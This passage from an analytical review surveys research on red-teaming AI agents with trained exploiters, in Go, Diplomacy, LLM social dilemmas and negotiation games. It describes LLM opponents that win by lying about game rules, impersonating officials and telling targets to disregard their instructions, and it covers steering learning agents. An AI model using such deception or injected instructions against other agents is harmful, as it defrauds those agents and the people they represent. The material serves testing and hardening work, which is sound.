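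In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed that a superhuman program could lose under rules that people would accept. Their trained adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, at superhuman settings. The best-known attack lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a threat KataGo did not detect in time. The adversaries weren't good at Go in general, but the attack also worked on other Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

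Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One trained the program on positions from the attack, another alternated between training new attackers and retraining the program, and the third used a different kind of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none stopped newly trained adversaries, most of which found new versions of the same ring attack. A developer who repairs a weakness therefore needs to train a new exploiter against the repaired agent, because the old exploiter's failure shows only that its own attack no longer works.

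KataGo did not rely on its opponent to cooperate, and it lost because the adversary led it into positions that it evaluated incorrectly. An exploiter facing a cooperative agent may only need to defect.

### One exploiter among six copies

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe and need one another's support to make progress. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* used a version without messages, in which players can cooperate only through their moves. Its exploiter samples candidate moves, predicts the other players' moves by sampling from the agent's strategy, and picks the candidate with the highest estimated value.

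A player only as good as the six copies of the agent it played against would win one-seventh of the games, or 14.3%. The strongest exploiters won 48%. Training made the agents harder for weak exploiters to exploit, but did little to stop the strongest ones.

In three tests of the same agent, the exploiter's winning margin depended heavily on how the exploiter was built. With a single sample of the other players' moves, it beat copies of the agent by 0.008, which is indistinguishable from zero. With four samples, the margin was 0.129. A stronger exploiter that also used the agent's own move suggestions and its estimates of who was winning won by 0.341.

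As the paper warned, a low margin may mean only that the six copies united against the exploiter, and a single agent couldn't rely on that help after deployment. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent, trained entirely through self-play, that fits this description quite well. An agent that had learned from human games did extremely badly in games with six copies of the self-play agent, but a single copy underperformed when it played with six agents trained on human games.

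A test with six copies of the agent therefore needs a second test in which one copy plays among strangers. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports both kinds of test for an agent called SearchBot. An expert human could not exploit it, even in repeated play. In 116 anonymous games with people on a Diplomacy website, its average score was 26.6%, compared with 14.3% for the average player.

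Copies of an agent can also fail to unite when they should. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, an exploiter playing Germany captured one of England's home territories when England had no military units left. The GPT-4 agent playing England still described Germany as one of the powers "prioritizing welfare and upholding non-aggression pacts". Another copy, playing France, did not try to organise a defence. The agents' written reasoning showed that England hadn't recognised the attack, whereas the final scores would have shown only the loss.

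### Trust and Split

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* applied the procedure to language models in a social dilemma. Its main game, Trust and Split, has ten rounds. In each round, two players divide ten coins, and each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Every coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both submit their claims at the same time. The game reveals the hands and claims before the next round, so a player can discover a lie and respond to it.

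The players do best together if they tell the truth and let the one with the winning hand take all ten coins. Each then gets 100 points in half of the rounds and 0 in the rest, for an average of 50. If both claim every coin in every round, they get five coins each and average 27.5 points.

If one player always claims everything while the other follows the honest plan, the greedy player averages 52.5 points and the honest one 25. The greedy player earns only 2.5 points a round more than it would by cooperating, but its partner loses 25. If the greedy player also convinces its partner in every round that the partner has the losing hand, the greedy player averages 55 and the partner gets nothing. Either kind of exploitation would look almost harmless if we measured only the exploiter's gain.

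The experimenters first trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families through self-play, rewarding each player for its own points. All the models became greedy. In Trust and Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins.

A second group of agents learned from the sum of both players' rewards. They earned the maximum possible reward with one another, but they yielded completely to the greedy agents, which then earned the maximum. Shared-reward agents in Melting Pot failed in a similar way, but lack of skill is a less likely explanation here because these agents scored perfectly together.

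The experimenters next tested a model they hadn't trained, GPT-5 nano, the smallest in OpenAI's 2025 GPT-5 family. They froze it and trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to earn as much as possible against it, changing only a small add-on to Qwen's roughly 7 billion parameters. Qwen played badly at first, but after about 150 training steps it began to exploit GPT-5 nano, and the gap between their rewards kept growing. GPT-5 nano would have looked safe if the training had stopped after 100 steps.

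Qwen's tactics included lying about the rules. It sometimes claimed that scissors beats rock, then proposed to take the larger share, and GPT-5 nano accepted. This is a striking failure, since the real rule is common knowledge. GPT-5 nano was a small, cheap model even in 2025, and it ran with low reasoning effort, so the paper goes too far in treating it as an example of the most advanced models. The experiment shows that a modest open model can learn to exploit a commercial one, but we can infer little from it about how today's leading models would respond.

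### The same attack on a reciprocating agent

The paper's alternative is a training method called Advantage Alignment. Standard reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning that it turned out better for the agent than its usual behaviour in that situation. Advantage Alignment also considers the partner's advantage, and whether the agent has been doing well so far. It gives each action the weight

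weight = A + βγ × B × P

Here A is the agent's advantage from the action and B is the partner's. P is the sum of the agent's advantages from earlier rounds, with older rounds counting for less. β sets how strongly the partner's interests count, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. Training makes actions with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

Suppose βγ is 1 and a generous action lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. If the interaction has gone well and P is 2, the weight is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, so the agent becomes more generous. If it has gone badly and P is −2, the weight is −1 + 3 × (−2) = −7, so the agent becomes less generous. The rule rewards the agent for helping a partner when things have gone well and for withholding help when they haven't, even though it has no explicit term for cooperation or punishment.

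The agents trained through self-play, and in half of the games they met earlier versions of themselves. This variety mattered because agents that meet only their current copies can get stuck defecting. The experimenters repeated the training eight times for each game and averaged the results.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned tit-for-tat. In Trust and Split, they cooperated with their copies and with the summed-reward agents, and almost always defected against the greedy agents. They could also forgive a defection. In one game, the partner claimed all ten coins despite having the losing hand, and the agent did the same in the next round. When the partner went back to claiming nothing with a losing hand, the agent did too.

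The agents were less forgiving in Split No-Comm, a game without messages in which players divide hats, books and balls whose values are public. One defection could end cooperation permanently. The agents lost little to defectors but reached only about 86% of the full cooperative payoff with one another.

Finally, the experimenters froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained an exploiter against it with the same learning method that had beaten GPT-5 nano. This time the exploiter found no way to get ahead and learned to cooperate, because nothing else earned it more. The comparison isn't entirely even, since the Advantage Alignment agent had trained on this game and GPT-5 nano had not. But the result is much better evidence that an agent resists exploitation than a high self-play score, which the summed-reward agents also had.

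The exploitability found by training a partner is still only a lower bound, and the game's payoffs make some exploits hard to find. Suppose an exploiter cooperates for nine rounds, then draws the losing hand in round ten and lies to get all the coins. It gains 10 points on a total of about 500, or 2%, while the agent loses 100. A learner trained on its own reward has little incentive to discover this trick, and the gain would barely show in a graph of average rewards. An exploiter rewarded for reducing the agent's score would get 100 points for the same lie, ten times as much.

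## Lowball offers and hostile bargaining partners

A bargaining agent can always refuse a deal, so to exploit it, a hostile partner has to get it to accept bad terms. The partner may make a low offer and wait, or it may open with an extreme price, repeat its demands, insult the agent or lie to it. Tests with such partners measure how little the agent will settle for and check whether it ever accepts less than its reservation value.

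### The lowest offer an agent accepts

In the ultimatum game, a proposer makes a single offer to share a sum of money with a responder, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. If the sum is $10 and the players will never meet again, a responder that wants as much money as possible should accept $1, because the alternative is nothing. Accepting a low offer could be a mistake if the players will meet again, since refusing now might bring better offers later.

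Accepting less than the reservation value is a mistake in both versions. Suppose the sum is 100 and the responder has to spend 30 to carry out the deal. It gains 1 by accepting 31 but loses 5 by accepting 25. A test that sets the reservation value at zero can't catch this mistake, because every positive offer is then worth taking.

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, measured the lowest offer that Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, would accept. The sum ranged from 2 to 10 units, offers were whole numbers, and they repeated each configuration 100 times. Gemma's switching point, the lowest offer it accepted more than half the time, was close to 1, so it accepted almost any positive offer.

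Gemma was much more generous as a proposer. In a version that described the players as male or female, it offered 46% to 48% of the sum on average. Two copies of Gemma would therefore split the money almost evenly, and the responder would rarely receive a low offer, but a different partner could offer 1 unit out of 10 and keep 9.

The study also estimated how much Gemma dislikes getting less than its partner. In the model it uses, an offer of x from a sum of P is worth

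x − α × (P − 2x)

to a responder that would get the smaller part. P − 2x is the gap between the two players' payoffs, and α is how strongly the responder minds it. Refusing is worth 0. Corazzini and colleagues put α at 0.454 for Gemma, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 for people. But a responder with that α would refuse anything below 2.38 units out of 10, which doesn't fit a switching point near 1. Accepting 1 unit out of 10 implies that α is at most 1/8, while accepting 1 out of 4 implies only that it is at most 1/2. The small sums and whole-number offers may have inflated the estimate, so the switching point is probably the more useful result.

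An agent can have a switching point that looks fairly safe and still be seriously exploitable. Suppose an agent with a reservation value of 30 accepts an offer of 25 in 40% of trials. Its switching point is above 25, but if it decides independently each time, an opponent that makes the offer five times has a 92% chance of getting it accepted. A tester should therefore report how often the agent accepts each offer, especially those below its reservation value.

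Acceptance rates also mean something different when the game continues after a refusal. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, gave the proposer up to five attempts to divide $10. They told six models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, to be greedy, fair or selfless. When both players were fair, they always reached a deal. A greedy proposer reached one 95% of the time with a selfless responder and 93.7% with a greedy one. Telling the responder to be greedy rather than selfless made almost no difference to how often they reached a deal, but deal rates don't measure how the players split the money.

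Yadav and colleagues count a responder as rational if it accepts the first offer. That standard is too strict for a five-round game, because a responder loses nothing by refusing an offer before the last round. A responder that turns down $2 and then accepts $4 earns twice as much as it would have by accepting the first offer.

All of these models are fairly old, and newer reasoning models may accept lower offers in a one-shot game. In *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), models that reasoned before answering came closer to choosing the option with the highest expected payoff. That finding comes from experiments such as choosing between a gamble and a sure sum, so applying it to the ultimatum game is a guess. If it does apply, a low switching point in a newer model could reflect better calculation rather than pliability.

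### How an opening offer can decide the split

A price negotiation gives the agent more chances to protect itself and the partner more ways to influence it. Suppose a seller will accept no less than 60 and a buyer will pay no more than 100, so the surplus is 40. The seller asks for 100 and tends to meet the buyer halfway.

| Buyer's opening offer | Final price | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Total gain |
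| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 24 | 62 | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| 16 | 58 | −2 | 42 | 40 |

Every deal in the table is equally efficient, but the seller gets half of the surplus at 80 and only a twentieth at 62. A seller that checks the price against its floor would reject the deal at 58 but could still accept the one at 62. To avoid the deal at 62 as well, the seller has to keep the buyer's opening offer from determining the price.

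In negotiation, an anchor is an opening number that pulls the final price towards it. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' car sales, described earlier, a buyer or seller who knew both sides' limits drifted towards the demanding offer of one who didn't. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) studied anchoring in more detail in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Their agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, model, warranty and delivery date. Each agent had randomly drawn priorities, and in some conditions one or both agents received a ranked summary of what the other side wanted.

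This information should help the agent that has it. For example, a seller that learns how badly the buyer wants an SUV can charge more for one. The table gives each side's average result on a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the best possible contract. Each condition had 100 negotiations, all with the open model Qwen3-235B.

| Who knows the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
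| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling only the seller about the buyer's priorities helped the buyer. The seller did worse by 0.044, which is less than twice the standard error and so could be chance, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller.

The agents had understood the information, and by the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers could identify the seller's main priorities with over 70% accuracy. But sellers mostly used their knowledge to give buyers what the buyers wanted. When the two sides preferred different options for terms such as the model or warranty, the buyer got its choice 63% to 91% of the time. Sellers that gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as sellers that kept it.

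In the 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price depended strongly on the first price either agent proposed and only weakly on how much each agent cared about price. This fits anchoring, but the agents chose their own opening prices, so something else could have influenced both the first and final prices. A cleaner test would assign the opening offers at random, and a hostile test would use the opening offer that gets the opponent the best deal.

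Cosentino and colleagues also tried requiring each agent to name, before every offer, something it would give up and something it wanted in return. The requirement did not make the deals more efficient. Among informed agents, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%.

### Early concessions and revealed limits

An agent can also lose its bargaining position by revealing its reservation value. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models in a house sale. The asking price was $240,000, the buyer valued the house at $235,000 and the seller valued it at $225,000. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations.

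| Negotiators | Median price | Seller's share of the surplus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% |

When selling, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini often disclosed their reservation price early, despite instructions not to. A buyer that knows the seller's floor has no reason to offer much more. These results come from self-play, but Shah and colleagues report the price. An average over both roles would have hidden this weakness in the sellers.

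The study also measured how suddenly each negotiator made its concessions. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the offers and calculated

rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

where a is how quickly the curve moves and T is the number of rounds. A score near 1 means that nearly all the movement came in one short burst, while a score near 0 means that the negotiator kept conceding throughout.

This measure is a poor guide to who gets exploited. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, compared with 0.64 for people, yet it bought the house at the lowest price the seller could accept. As a seller, GPT-4o-mini was slightly more rigid than people and got none of the surplus. A negotiator's opening offer and the size of its concessions can matter more than when it concedes.

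The models also made poor use of a strong position. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues varied each side's time pressure and the quality of its alternatives. When the models had details of the house and neighbourhood, GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios, and o4-mini settled at a lower price when the seller was strong ($226,300) than when the seller was weak ($235,000). A partner wouldn't need real leverage against such a seller, since its prices barely depend on bargaining strength.

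### Deals worse than no deal

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, every agent had instructions to refuse unprofitable contracts, yet the least capable group of models often signed them. Nearly all of these failures came from two older models that don't reason before answering. One side lost money in 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's. The rate was 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was in the same capability group but can reason.

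Buyers made most of these mistakes. In 109 of 138 losing contracts, the buyer had agreed to pay more than its expected revenue, probably because its calculation was harder. The seller only had to compare the payment with its costs, while the buyer had to estimate its revenue from uncertain demand. A calculator that checks each contract before the agent signs it would catch these errors.

GPT-5.2 accepted no losing contracts in this part of the study, but its partner was a copy of itself with no special instructions to deceive it. The result shows that GPT-5.2 can follow the rule in an ordinary negotiation, but not that it will do so when a partner tries to persuade it not to.

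### Begging, insulting and unyielding sellers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested buyers against openly hostile sellers. They first trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, to buy products listed on Amazon as cheaply as possible. When a profitable deal is possible, the buyer is rewarded with its share of the surplus if it makes one. The reward is 0 if there is no deal and −1 if the buyer offers more than its budget, which also ends the negotiation.

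In one example, Qwen had a budget of $56 to buy a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. Before training, it opened at $50, then offered and paid its full budget, for a reward of 0. After training, it opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and claimed it could go no higher. The seller accepted $30, which gave Qwen 79% of the surplus.

During training, the buyer first learned to make very low opening offers, which led to many failed negotiations. It then moderated those offers, and later became more aggressive again while still closing about 90% of possible deals.

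The hostile sellers used the same model as the original seller, with a short extra instruction. One begged for a better price, another insulted and threatened the buyer, and the third refused almost every offer. Each buyer negotiated over 128 products that the trained buyer had not seen, four times per product in most tests. The table gives the average reward, with the deal rate in brackets.

| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging seller | Insulting seller | Unyielding seller |
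| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.77 (92%) | 0.70 (77%) | 0.50 (73%) | 0.12 (40%) |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 (92%) | 0.38 (89%) | 0.23 (64%) | 0.03 (7%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.34 (91%) | 0.29 (83%) | 0.07 (63%) | −0.07 (8%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.32 (92%) | 0.28 (83%) | 0.07 (58%) | −0.02 (4%) |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 0.01 (73%) | −0.02 (59%) | −0.16 (35%) | −0.37 (1%) |

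These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its summary table lists lower rewards for GPT-5.4 (0.126 with the insulting seller and about zero with the unyielding one), with no explanation for the difference.

The untrained Qwen is the clearest case of a buyer giving in to pressure. It offered more than its budget in 10% of negotiations with the neutral seller, 19% with the insulting seller and 37% with the unyielding one. GPT-5.4 never exceeded its budget. Its low reward with the unyielding seller is mostly due to failed negotiations, so it is not evidence that this seller exploited it.

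We can roughly estimate the seller's average share by subtracting the buyer's reward from the deal rate. Against GPT-5.4, the neutral seller got about 52% of the available surplus, the begging seller 51%, the insulting seller 41% and the unyielding seller only 4%. Hostility hurt the buyer without benefiting the seller, so these sellers were closer to worst-case partners than to best-responding ones.

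Toughness did help against the trained buyer, which had learned to take nearly all the surplus. The neutral seller got about 15% of it, the insulting seller 23% and the unyielding seller 28%. The begging seller got the least, about 7%.

The reward measures how much surplus the buyer takes, not how fairly it behaves. A buyer that closed every deal at an equal split would score 0.5, well below the trained buyer's 0.77 with the neutral seller. GPT-5.4 scores only 0.40 but is much closer to an equal split than the trained buyer. A developer who chose an agent by reward alone would pick one that could serve as an exploiter in another developer's test.

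Liu and colleagues also effectively ran that test by putting GPT-5.4 in the seller's role. It got about 73% of the surplus when it sold to a copy of itself, but only about 34% when it sold to the trained Qwen buyer. Some of the loss came from failed negotiations, since the deal rate fell from 91% to 75%. The Qwen buyer had never practised against GPT-5.4, so a buyer trained against it might do better.

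*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the trained buyers again. One seller negotiates privately with three of them but can send only seven messages in total. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning never offered or accepted a price below its cost, but in the deals it made, it kept only 18% of the gap between its cost and the list price. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-30B without reasoning, offered or accepted a price below cost in 36% and 38% of negotiations.

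Pliability doesn't fully explain GPT-5.1's small margin. The model made only 38% of its sales to the buyer with the largest budget, barely better than choosing at random, so it often bargained with the wrong buyer. It also did much better in a second market with five buyers, more varied budgets and no control over the buyers' opening offers, where it kept 42% of the room and closed 95% of negotiations. Several conditions changed at once, so we can't tell which helped.

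### Searching for a profitable opponent

A begging or insulting seller follows the tester's idea of hostility. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, instead let a search procedure find out what works. Red teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses, and here the only guide was the opponent's profit. The procedure works like this:

1. Give the opponent, GPT-5.2, ordinary instructions that explain the game and tell it to maximise its own payoff.
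2. Write three variants of each current set of instructions.
3. Have every variant play several games against the frozen target, and calculate its average profit.
4. Keep the four most profitable variants and repeat, for five rounds in total.
5. Play 20 games with the best instructions and 20 with the original ones.

Nobody specifies which tactics the search should try, and no human or model judges the conversations. The opponent's parameters never change, so the search takes less compute than training a network and works with a commercial model.

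Wang and colleagues used four games, each with at most ten turns. The agents could send messages as well as make offers, bids or contributions.

| Game | Set-up | What shows that the target did badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ultimatum bargaining | Two players divide 100, and each has a cost of 30 | Opponent earns more than 40 |
| Trade | The buyer values the item at 80, and it costs the seller 40 | Opponent earns more than 40 |
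| Public project | Each player gains 70 if they contribute at least 100 between them | Opponent earns more than 40 |
| Sealed-bid auction | Each player values the item at 30, and the winner pays its own bid | Opponent earns close to 30 |

In ultimatum bargaining, the costs leave a surplus of 100 − 30 − 30 = 40. If the opponent earns 45, the target must have earned −5, although it could have earned 0 by refusing. The same threshold of 40 applies to the trade. In the public project, an opponent that earns more than 40 has contributed less than 30, so the target has contributed more than the 70 that the project is worth to it. The auction is different because the loser pays nothing. An opponent that earns nearly 30 has won with a tiny bid that the target could easily have beaten.

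The next table gives the opponent's average profit before and after the search.

| Target | Ultimatum bargaining | Trade | Public project | Auction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 → 65.0 | 29.1 → 60.3 | 14.5 → 70.0 | 12.2 → 29.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 → 64.5 | 25.7 → 48.8 | 21.0 → 45.5 | 14.5 → 20.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 → 57.9 | 24.6 → 48.5 | 17.3 → 39.0 | 6.8 → 24.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 → 55.3 | 24.8 → 45.3 | 16.0 → 37.8 | 9.2 → 27.6 |
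| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 → 42.4 | 19.7 → 40.5 | 19.8 → 30.0 | 4.5 → 27.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 → 39.1 | 17.9 → 36.8 | 16.5 → 31.3 | 7.6 → 16.8 |

The opponent's profit rose in all 24 cases, and a better search might have raised it further. Before the search, the opponent earned 20 to 22 in ultimatum bargaining, almost exactly half of the surplus, so every target looked like a competent and fair negotiator. GPT-5.2's "before" score is a self-play score, because the opponent was the same model. New instructions alone raised the opponent's profit from 20.3 to 39.1.

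GPT-OSS-120B did worst. In every ultimatum game it accepted an offer of 5 out of 100 and lost 25 after its cost. In the public project it paid the entire 100 every time, while the opponent paid nothing.

GPT-5.2 seems to have done best by the opponent's ultimatum average, which stayed just below 40, but that average combines refusals with very bad deals. GPT-5.2 averaged −13.1, so the two sides' average profits add up to 26. Each completed deal adds 40 and each refusal adds 0, which implies that GPT-5.2 accepted in 13 of the 20 games (26/40 = 65%). In those games the opponent earned about 60 on average and GPT-5.2 lost about 20.

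Kimi-K2 accepted a deal in every game but lost only 2.4 on average. Kimi-K2 looks slightly more exploitable than GPT-5.2 if we measure only the opponent's profit, but GPT-5.2 lost far more money.

GPT-5.2 had a clean record in supply-chain bargaining, where the calculation is much harder than in the ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game, the target only has to check whether it is getting at least 30. Poor arithmetic is therefore unlikely to explain these losses, and the opponent's messages probably persuaded the target to ignore or misunderstand its own payoff.

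The GPT-5.2 estimate is imprecise. The paper labels its confidence intervals as ranges for the gain in profit, but they are centred on the final average. The printed interval for GPT-5.2 in ultimatum bargaining runs from 25.3 to 52.9. Subtracting the starting average of 20.3 gives a gain of about 5 to 33 points. An interval this wide is consistent with a mixture of refusals and very profitable deals.

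### What the winning opponents did

Some of the winning opponents used familiar bargaining tactics, opening with extreme offers, creating a sense of urgency, asking for the target's lowest price, or claiming they couldn't pay more. Others impersonated officials, invented rules for the game, or told the target to disregard its instructions. Some misrepresented the payoffs so that a terrible offer appeared to favour the target.

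Wang and colleagues sorted the opponents' messages into 21 categories across the four games, and about half of these involve a false authority or false instructions. This makes it hard to accept their conclusion that the opponents did not rely mainly on prompt injection, the practice of hiding commands in text that a model reads. They don't report how much profit each category produced.

The reason an agent accepts a low price affects what a developer should fix. An agent that gives in to hard bargaining is pliable, while one that believes a fake rule has a security problem and might bargain very well with an honest partner. The opponent's profit includes gains from both weaknesses. A tester could separate them by repeating the search with opponents that can make offers but can't send messages.

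### Hardening the targets against the same opponent

The search also produces a record of the target's worst mistakes, which Wang and colleagues used to improve the target. They selected games in which the target had lost money or, for the auction, games in which the opponent had earned at least 25. They asked the target to summarise what had gone wrong in a short list of rules, and added those rules to its instructions without changing its parameters.

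The hardened targets played the same opponent again. The table gives their average profit in ultimatum bargaining.

| Target | Before hardening | After hardening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.1 | 9.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.4 | 5.7 |

Average profits also became positive in the trade and the public project, and the opponent no longer earned 25 or more in any auction.

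The rules clearly prevented the worst losses, but that is a low standard, since a target that refused every offer would earn 0. The hardened targets averaged between 1.6 and 9.3 points out of 40, while an equal split would have given them 20. The paper doesn't report how often they reached a deal, so an average profit of 5 could mean that the target got an eighth of the surplus in every game, or half of it in a quarter of the games and refused in the rest.

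The rules also came from games with the same opponent that the hardened targets then faced. As with the repaired Go programs, a new opponent might still be able to exploit the targets. Wang and colleagues say that in preliminary tests, hardened targets still did well against newly optimised opponents in most settings, but a minority needed further rounds of attack and repair. They give no figures for those tests.

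## Partners that steer an agent while it learns

A test on a frozen agent measures what a partner can take from the agent as it is now. Some agents keep learning from their partners, and a partner can profit from such an agent by first changing how it behaves. For example, an agent that defects in every round of the prisoner's dilemma can't be exploited while it is frozen. But if it is still learning, a partner might reward it for cooperating until it cooperates consistently, then start defecting.

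### Bully

The simplest way to steer a learner is to play the same move in every round. Littman and Stone's *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (2001) described a strategy called Bully that does this, using the move that earns it the most once the other player best-responds. Powers and Shoham's algorithm always gave in to this kind of pure bully.

In their version of Chicken, each player gets 3 if both yield and 1 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 3.5 and the other gets 1.5.

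| Bully's move | Other player's best reply | Bully earns | Other player earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yield | Dare | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Dare | Yield | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Bully therefore always dares. Littman and Stone paired it with Q-learners, which estimate how much each move earns and usually play the best one. The learners moved at random 10% of the time, so they still dared in about 5% of rounds after learning to yield. Over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds, Bully averaged 3.375 points, which is what it would earn if the learner yielded in the other 95% (0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1). By the same arithmetic, the learner averaged 1.475. When two of the simplest learners played each other, they averaged about 2.45.

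A test that froze the learner while it was still choosing to dare would have missed this, because Bully would have earned only 1 point a round.

Bully does badly against itself because both copies keep daring forever. It also gains little in the prisoner's dilemma, where its best commitment is to defect and the learner soon defects too. A partner has to change its behaviour over time to earn more there. Littman and Stone suggested that a strategy could teach a simple Q-learner to cooperate, exploit it for a few rounds, and then go back to cooperating. They thought that building such a strategy would require detailed knowledge of the learning algorithm.

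### What steering adds to commitment

A player's Stackelberg value is the most it can earn by committing to one fixed strategy, which may be a random mix of moves. This is a useful baseline for steering because any reasonable learner ends up best-responding to a partner whose strategy never changes. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews when a partner that changes its strategy can earn more.

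Many learning algorithms guarantee "no regret", meaning that over a long game they earn nearly as much per round as the best single move would have. A partner can still manipulate them. In Hartline's example, the partner plays Up for the first half of the rounds and Down for the rest. This manipulation works with the payoffs below, where the partner's payoff is listed first.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
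| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner plays Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Partner plays Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the learner always plays the move that would have earned the most so far. Real no-regret algorithms add some randomness, which changes the numbers slightly. During 50 rounds of Up, the learner plays Left and earns 5 points. When the partner switches to Down, the learner keeps playing Left and loses those 5 points in five rounds. Middle is now the best reply, but its total still includes the 50 points it would have lost earlier, so the learner plays Right for the remaining 45 rounds. The partner earns 2 points in each, for a total of 90.

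The partner's Stackelberg value is 0. If the partner plays a fixed mix of actions, the learner plays Right only when that mix includes Up at least half the time, and the partner then earns nothing on average from Right.

The learner finishes with 0 points and no regret, since always playing Middle or Right would also have earned 0 and always playing Left would have lost 45. But it would have earned 45 more points by playing Middle whenever it played Right. Algorithms with no *swap* regret avoid this kind of mistake. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that a partner can't earn more than its Stackelberg value per round from them in the long run. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any algorithm without this property, there is some game in which a partner can earn significantly more than its Stackelberg value by steering it.

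The guarantee does not protect an agent from a Bully. A Bully earns exactly its Stackelberg value, so an agent can be safe from steering and still yield in every round of Chicken. The guarantee also applies to only one learner at a time. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that a partner may still be able to manipulate several learners jointly, even if none of them has swap regret.

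The 2019 paper also proves that ordinary no regret is enough when the learner has only two moves. Such a learner is safe in the prisoner's dilemma, but only because it ends up defecting. Learners that choose how to respond to earlier rounds have many more than two strategies, so the result doesn't apply to them.

### Opponent shaping

Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on how the other player learns. Its usual target is a naive learner, which treats its partner as fixed and updates its strategy after each game:

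new strategy = old strategy + step size × (the direction that most improves its return against the partner's latest strategy)

The last term depends on what the partner just did, so the partner can influence how the learner changes next. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two well-known methods. LOLA (2018) uses an explicit model of the opponent to calculate how its own actions will affect the opponent's next update. M-FOS (2022), which needs no such model, treats a long series of games as one game and learns which behaviour works best over the whole series. Advantage Alignment, the training method that produced reciprocating agents in Trust and Split, comes from the same line of research.

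An agent can learn in two ways, and a tester has to know which applies. Its parameters may change between games, as in the formula above, or it may adapt within one episode or conversation while its parameters stay fixed. The latter is called in-context learning, and a frozen language model can still do it. A test on a frozen agent can therefore detect in-context steering if the games are long enough, but it can't detect steering that works by changing the agent's parameters.

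### Extorting an agent that adapts in context

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied both kinds of learning in 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent scored 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 2 and the other scored −1. The agents were small neural networks with access to the whole history of the game. The paper separated the process into three steps.

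1. They trained an agent against many partners, each with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. The agent learned to work out what kind of partner it had and switch to the best response within the episode.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one.
3. They paired two extortioners and let both keep learning. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within an episode, and the updates to their parameters then reinforced the change.

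The second step is an ordinary exploiter test, and its result depends on the learning method. With the paper's own method, the extortioner earned about 0.9 points a round, far above the payoff for mutual defection but slightly below the payoff for mutual cooperation. With A2C, a standard method, it earned about 1.25. The A2C agents were also less stable in the third step, where some pairs moved towards cooperation and later returned to defection.

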